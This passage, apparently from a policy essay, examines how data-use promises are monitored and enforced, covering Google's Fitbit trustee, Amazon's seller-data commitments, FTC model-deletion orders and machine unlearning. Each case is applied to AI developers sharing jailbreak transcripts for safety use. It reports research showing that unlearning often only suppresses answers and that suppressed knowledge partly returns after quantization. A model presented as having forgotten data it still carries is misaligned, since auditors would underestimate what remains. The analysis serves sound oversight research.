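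Checking the data itself took longer. The CMA (2023) reported that in the spring of 2023 ING was still studying Google's internal data controls and planning how to trace data flows, including any use of copies in secondary storage. Six months later, the CMA's *Q3 2023 update report* (2023) described the same work in almost the same words, and ING was still planning the tracing. By then ING had been in the job for a year and a half, with a right to look inside the company. Tracing a developer's 1,000 jailbreaks through a rival's systems would probably also take an auditor more than a few weeks.

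ING did not tell the CMA of any breach in these reports. It also found none in the spring and summer of 2024 (CMA, 2024) or in the last quarter of that year.

However, the limits on data were not yet in force. The CMA's *Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2023) explains that they were to start only once Google had removed third-party cookies. Google never removed them. It dropped the plan in July 2024 in favour of asking users to choose, and dropped that idea too in April 2025. The CMA's early summary tables marked Google "compliant" on its use of data, although the CMA acknowledged in the text that these obligations had not begun.

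In October 2025 the CMA (2025) released Google from all the commitments, reasoning that its concerns had depended on the removal of the cookies. All fifteen respondents to its consultation objected, partly because Google might revive the plan, but the CMA saw no evidence that Google intended to. The case therefore provides useful evidence about how a trustee prepares to check a data restriction, but not about whether Google would have complied with this one.

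### Amazon and its sellers' data

Amazon had already shown that an internal policy may not be enough to restrict how data is used. It competes with the sellers on its online marketplace and can see which of their products sell well. Company policy barred staff from using data about individual sellers to develop Amazon's own products, but in April 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had done so. That July, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told Congress he couldn't guarantee that nobody had ever violated the policy.

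In December 2022, after an investigation that began in 2019, the European Commission made a set of promises by Amazon legally binding, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data* (2022). Amazon may no longer use sellers' private data in its own retail business. The ban covers totals as well as figures for individual sellers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amazon commitments addressing allegation of non-public data usage by EU Commission*. Including totals closes a loophole, because if one seller makes 95 of every 100 sales in a category, the category total is close to that seller's own sales.

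An independent trustee also monitors Amazon, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Amazon's EU pledges to be legally binding*. After consulting other companies, the Commission also got Amazon to add a central complaints system for sellers and delivery companies that suspect a breach, according to CDE Almería's *Commission accepts commitments by Amazon*. Google's Fitbit terms include a fast dispute procedure, but only for companies that need access to Fitbit data or Android software, not for complaints about advertising.

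Complaints can help a trustee decide where to look. A seller may notice that Amazon launched a close copy of one of their products just after its sales rose. Amazon could have got the idea from its public bestseller lists, so the copy proves little by itself, but it gives the trustee a product, a date and a team to investigate. The sender of a jailbreak file could provide similar leads, for example if a string they had planted in the file turned up in a rival's model.

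Regulators still accept promises of this type. On 1 April 2026, the CMA published further commitments from Google after consulting on proposals about app review, app ranking and the use of data (CMA, *Google's mobile platform*).

### A monitor paid by the company it monitors

Google proposes and pays the Fitbit trustee. Agustín Reyna of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, doubted from the start that a trustee could be effective when separating the data was so complicated. He told the Robotics Law Journal (2021) that leaving the data silos "in the hands of Google is simply too risky".

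The concern about pay is that a trustee who finds too many problems may not get hired again. ING won its second job with Google fourteen months after its first. But a trustee also needs regulators' approval, and one that overlooked a major breach would have trouble getting it in future.

The Fitbit terms protect the trustee's independence from Google. Google's payments must not impede that independence, and Google can't replace the trustee without the Commission's consent. If the Commission rejects all of Google's candidates twice, it chooses one itself. Google may object to the trustee's choice of technical expert, but the Commission can overrule the objection. In the UK, the CMA and ING together interviewed candidates for the technical expert role, and the CMA required continuing checks for conflicts of interest. Facebook's privacy assessors had fewer protections of this kind before 2019,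 and the White House accord does not specify any for the auditors that AI developers have promised to hire.

Better still, the regulator could collect a fee and hire the trustee itself. AI developers could do something similar without a regulator by paying into a common fund and letting the companies that sent the data choose the auditor.

Secrecy is probably a bigger weakness than pay. The CMA kept much of ING's work confidential, especially its investigation of Google's internal systems. This was reasonable, since details could expose trade secrets or help an attacker. But readers who don't know how thorough the tests were can't tell how much to trust a clean report.

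Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is breaking its promise, and the trustee then reports no breach. If the trustee's tests would expose a real breach nine times out of ten, and never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1%

If the tests would expose a breach only one time in five, it falls to

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

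A trustee could help readers tell these cases apart without revealing secrets by planting test records where they shouldn't be and publishing how many its own checks found. The Fitbit terms leave room for this because they exempt data from employees' accounts that Google uses to test its compliance.

### Keeping data out and limiting what is learned

Google promised that one part of the company would not have the Fitbit data. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement mostly limits how data is used, so the recipient may put it into its systems, but only for certain purposes. An auditor can check who has the data much more easily than how it is used.

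To check that the data stays separate, the auditor needs a list of everything that can read it. If an advertising service is on the list, Google has broken its promise, whatever its engineers intended or gained. The auditor doesn't have to understand the advertising system's calculations, because a system can't learn directly from data that never enters it.

If a rule limits how data are used, an auditor can't prove a violation by finding the data in the system, because they are supposed to be there. The auditor has to work out what the system learned from the data and which of its later decisions relied on what it learned. For a trained model, this could require training a second version without the data.

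The number of things to check also grows quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 Google services may read the health data and each passes results to ten others. The trustee can confirm that no advertising service reads the data directly by checking 12 approvals. But confirming that nothing learned from the data reaches advertising requires checking 120 more connections, and another 1,200 if each of those services also passes results to ten more. This helps explain why Google said that preventing algorithm contamination would be burdensome, and why the Commission was willing to tolerate the contamination.

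A limit on use can be hard to check even for a single small piece of data, as with Private State Tokens, one of Google's Privacy Sandbox tools. These tokens let one website tell another that a visitor seems trustworthy, without revealing who the visitor is. Websites were supposed to use them only against spam and fraud. A website that issued tokens had to declare their purpose in a free text box, but nobody validated the answer. Each token could carry one of six values, and the issuer decided what they meant.

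The CMA (2024) worried that websites could use the values to sort visitors for other purposes, and noted that the design made it hard to tell what a token was for. Google agreed to publish the declared purposes and considered replacing the text box with a fixed list. A list would make the declarations easier to compare but, as with the FBI's menu of reasons, would not make them more likely to be true.

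An exclusion can also fail. Someone may make a copy that isn't on the map, which is why ING planned to look into secondary storage. An employee who works with health data and later moves to advertising will remember some of what they learned. The auditor also has to be sure the list of services is complete, which depends on how well the company knows its own systems. Facebook's engineers admitted in 2021 that they did not have that kind of control over their systems.

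AI developers could still use exclusions for much of their shared safety data. A developer that received 1,000 jailbreaks from a rival would keep them in a restricted store, open only to its safety team and to the training run for a separate filter. No one with access could work on the teams that build the main model. An auditor would compare the store's access logs with the approvals, then check whether the settings of the main model's training runs include the jailbreaks, anything derived from them or the filter's output.

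An ordinary auditor with good technical help could carry out these checks. The drawback is that the company would have to rely on the filter to stop the attacks, without training its main model to resist them.

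## Everalbum: ordering the deletion of trained models

Google promised to keep Fitbit data out of its advertising systems. If a company breaks that kind of promise and trains a model on the data, deleting the data afterwards doesn't change the model. A model deletion order therefore requires the company to destroy models or algorithms built from wrongly used data, as well as the data itself. The FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum, a photo storage company, is one of the best-documented examples.

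### From photo storage to face recognition

About 12 million people installed Everalbum's app, Ever. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, in 2017 the company added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them, and many users could not turn it off until April 2019. Between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum extracted millions of face images from users' photos, combined them with public datasets, and used the combined images to develop its own face recognition technology.

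Everalbum made four training sets this way. It discarded the technology it built with two of them and submitted the version built with a third to NIST for accuracy testing. It used the last version in its app and in products it sold to businesses under the name Paravision, for purposes such as security and payments.

For that last version, Everalbum used only the photos of people who had switched face recognition on. Many had agreed through a pop-up message, which said that Ever used the technology to create albums of them and their friends. The company then used their photos for a different purpose, but the FTC did not make this a separate charge. It accused Everalbum of misleading users about their control over face recognition, and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts after telling them it would delete the photos. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying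 the charges.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. Because any contribution was enough, the FTC didn't have to measure how much the photos had improved a model. It also didn't have to separate proper training from improper training, because the order covered all users' faces, including those of users who had agreed to face recognition.

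The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) thought this was the first FTC settlement to require a company to delete intellectual property built from the data. FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra (2021) welcomed the change but regretted that Everalbum paid no penalty. He pointed out that in 2019 the FTC had let Google and Facebook keep technology they had improved with improperly obtained data.

### A sworn statement as proof

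Everalbum had to confirm the deletions in statements sworn under penalty of perjury and submit a fuller report a year later. The FTC could demand records on ten days' notice, interview employees who agreed to talk, and pose as a customer. The order did not require an outside auditor.

The company, by then renamed Paravision, submitted its report in May 2022. Its chief executive swore that the company had already confirmed the deletions to the FTC, and that it had not trained the technology it sold on data from Ever. The published report doesn't explain how the company searched for copies, although its earlier statements to the FTC may have done so. The report is only the company's word, backed by the threat of prosecution for lying, but Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a law firm's overview of these orders, treats it as proof that FTC orders have led companies to destroy algorithms.

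Outsiders can read the report only because the World Privacy Forum spent years requesting its release, as described in *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that the company said it had deleted the data and algorithms before the order became final. An inspection after that would have been difficult, because the inspector would have had no old models to compare with the new ones.

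### Other deletion orders

Regulators have issued similar orders against companies of very different sizes.

| Company | Year | Source of the data | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Facebook profiles | The data and any "algorithms or equations" that originated from it |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo | 2022 | Children using a weight-management app | Models and algorithms developed with the children's data |
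| Rite Aid | 2023 | Face recognition in its pharmacies | Customers' photos and videos, and models derived from them |
| Alipay | 2025 | Customers of the payment service Kakao Pay | A model that scored customers' ability to pay |

The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica also required the company to name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it. A sender could use such a list to trace copies of its jailbreaks. But the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica* reports that the company had filed for bankruptcy the year before and never responded to the FTC's complaint.

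WW and Kurbo had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). Rite Aid had to hire outside assessors to assess its information security, but the FTC relied on a yearly certificate from the company's chief executive for compliance with the order as a whole.

The Alipay case most resembles an exchange of jailbreaks, because one company had passed the data to another. In 2018 Kakao Pay sent Alipay information about roughly 16 million users, which Alipay used to build the scoring model for Apple. South Korea's privacy regulator fined Kakao Pay about $4.2 million and ordered Alipay to destroy the model (PIPC, 2025). Kakao Pay sued over its own sanctions and lost in June 2026. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that users had consented to identity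 checks and billing, but not to the calculation of scores.

The remedy may be going out of favour in the United States. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai nearly three million users' photos, with no formal agreement and no limits on use. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026 and did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai certified in April, twelve years after getting the photos, that it had deleted them, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from the deleted ones survive. According to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador called deletions of data and algorithms "the more extreme measures" on the day of the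 settlement, but kept them as an option.

### Deleting a frontier model

Paravision replaced its technology and stayed in business. A frontier developer would have much more to lose. If a rival added 1,000 jailbreak transcripts of 2,000 tokens each to an initial training run of 20 trillion tokens, the transcripts would make up one ten-millionth of the data. If the run cost $100 million, destroying the model would cost $100,000 per transcript, not counting the effect on customers who depended on it.

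The Everalbum wording would still cover this model, since the developer built it "in part" with the transcripts. But a court would probably hesitate to order its destruction. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, defended the remedy as relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law" (quoted by Mintz). The rival's lawyers would argue that destroying this model would not meet that description.

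Deletion takes much less work if the company first used the transcripts in fine-tuning. It could return to the checkpoint saved just before that stage and repeat the later training without them. A sharing agreement could require the recipient to keep this checkpoint for a few years, which would make a deletion order far more realistic.

Even then, the model may already have generated training data for its successors or graded their answers. If every model helps to train two new ones, the original has 14 descendants after three generations (2 + 4 + 8). It is debatable whether the company "developed" these descendants using the transcripts. Wording like that of the Cambridge Analytica order, which covered anything that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data, would probably cover more of them. No order could recall copies of an openly available model that customers had downloaded.

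Deletion could also make people less safe. If the rival trained one model both to resist the attacks and to write better code, deleting it would remove that resistance along with the improperly gained coding ability.

### Unlearning as an alternative

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a model without starting again. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should have a strict meaning. If *D* is all the training data and *F* is the part to forget, unlearning succeeds when

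Unlearn(model trained on *D*, *F*) ≈ model trained on *D* without *F*

Here ≈ means that the two differ by no more than an agreed tolerance. Because training is partly random, the comparison is, strictly speaking, between the ranges of models each procedure could produce.

Yoon and colleagues find that much of what researchers call unlearning only stops a model from giving certain answers. Their example is a model trained on mathematical reasoning data that its developer had no permission to use. After supposed unlearning, the model may fail the questions in that dataset but still be better at other mathematics because it trained on them, and a sender of safety data would want that improvement removed.

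The suppressed answers often come back too. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested models after compressing them to 4 bits per weight, a common way to make models cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove before compression, and 83% after it. An auditor who tested only the uncompressed model would have greatly underestimated how much of that knowledge remained.

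Researchers still judge other unlearning methods against retraining without the data, but retraining costs too much for modern language models, as *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) explains. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) add that testing a model cannot show that the data's influence is gone from connected systems, such as an external memory, or that it will stay gone after later updates.

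Unlearning is an especially poor fit for the 1,000 transcripts. A model retrained without them might be so similar to the existing one that a test could not distinguish successful unlearning from doing nothing. If unlearning did work, the model might forget how to resist the attacks. If the transcripts were added during fine-tuning, repeating that stage without them would be simpler and more convincing than unlearning.

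### Claims under a private contract

The regulators in these cases were protecting people's personal data. A developer whose rival misused its jailbreaks would more likely have to sue for breach of contract. In the United States, it would have to show that a breach was more likely than not. It could have the court make the rival produce its records, but it would first need enough specific facts to avoid dismissal. A contractual right to an audit would let the developer see records without suing.

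Even after proving the breach, the sender would have to establish its loss with reasonable certainty. Damages are meant to put the sender in the position it would have been in if the rival had kept its promise, but nobody can say how many customers changed supplier because a coding model solved 1% more problems. A sender that proves a breach but no loss may get a token sum, such as one dollar. Courts sometimes award the fee that the recipient would have paid for permission, but the right to train on a competitor's jailbreaks has no real market price.

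The parties can avoid that calculation by fixing a sum in the contract. US courts generally enforce agreed damages if they are a reasonable forecast of a loss that is hard to measure, but refuse to enforce a penalty. This makes it difficult to deter breaches that are hard to detect. If a breach is worth $10 million to the recipient and the chance of getting caught is 5%, the sum must be at least $200 million to deter it (0.05 × 200 = 10). A judge who thinks the sender lost $10 million would probably call that a penalty. Courts are more likely to enforce smaller sums for failures that an auditor can prove, such as a training run missing from the log.

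An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is useful if the sender acts early. A judge may well order a rival to stop using the file, because an honest company loses nothing by complying. Asking the judge to have a finished model withdrawn is a much larger request, because the judge would weigh the harm to the rival and its customers against an uncertain benefit to the sender.

The sender can also sue under trade-secret law. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It applies to someone who uses a secret despite a duty to limit its use, which is a good description of a purpose restriction. The sender can claim the rival's unjust gains or a reasonable royalty, and a court can award additional damages of up to twice that amount if the misuse was wilful and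 malicious. But a jailbreak stops being secret once somebody posts it online, and the rival is free to use an attack that its testers discovered independently.

### The claim over 1,000 transcripts

Suppose the sender in the opening example planted ten random strings in its transcripts before sharing them "for safety use only". When the rival releases a much better coding model, three of the strings rank first in their pools, which is good evidence that the rival trained the model on the transcripts.

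The claim could fail here if the rival replies that it was only teaching the model to refuse the attacks.

If the case continues, the sender may obtain the training log, which shows one run that combined the transcripts with 5,000 ordinary conversations and 20,000 programming problems. An engineer testifies that the extra material kept the model from refusing harmless requests and losing its programming skill. That is a normal precaution, though 20,000 problems seems like a lot, and experts for each side could disagree about whether so many were needed. Without a message or witness revealing another motive, the judge might reasonably believe the engineer.

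Suppose the sender finds a message in which a manager asks for the transcripts to be added "to help the coding launch". This proves a breach, but the sender still has to show that it caused a loss. The sender's expert repeats the fine-tuning 18 times with the transcripts and 18 times without, and finds an average gain of 0.3 percentage points. With the run-to-run variation assumed earlier, the standard error is 0.5 points, so the true gain could easily be zero. The sender may therefore collect only a token sum, unless the contract fixed the damages.

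The sender would not have needed the message if the contract had allowed training only a separate filter. Agreeing on damages in advance would have removed the need to measure the gain.

### Repeated dealing and whistleblowers

A company that expects to win in court may still decide not to cheat. Members of the Frontier Model Forum repeatedly send one another warnings, and a sender can stop sharing with a rival on much weaker evidence than a judge would require. Suppose the warnings are worth $5 million a year to each member, and a member caught cheating would lose them for five years. With a 20% chance of discovery, cheating costs the member $5 million on average (0.20 × 5 years × $5 million a year). For a frontier company whose models are already as good as the sender's, 1,000 jailbreaks may well be worth less than that.

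This reasoning is weaker for a company that receives much more than it sends, or one that plans to leave. A false alarm can also get an innocent company excluded, and its users then lose the protection that the warnings provided. Each sender should decide for itself, because competitors that jointly shut out a rival may break antitrust law.

Whistleblowers make discovery more likely, and they can supply the evidence of purpose that the sender lacked. Suppose 20 employees know about a forbidden training run, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

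1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

in one year, and about 70% over three. Training a large model usually takes many people, some of whom later work for competitors. A former employee, Christopher Wylie, helped expose Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in 2018, after Facebook's formal checks had failed to stop it.

Employees may stay silent because they fear losing their jobs or shares, or because they signed confidentiality agreements. A careful cheat would also tell fewer people, and if only three knew, the chance of a report would fall to about 6% a year. An engineer who finds the transcripts in an unlabelled folder has no reason to report anything.
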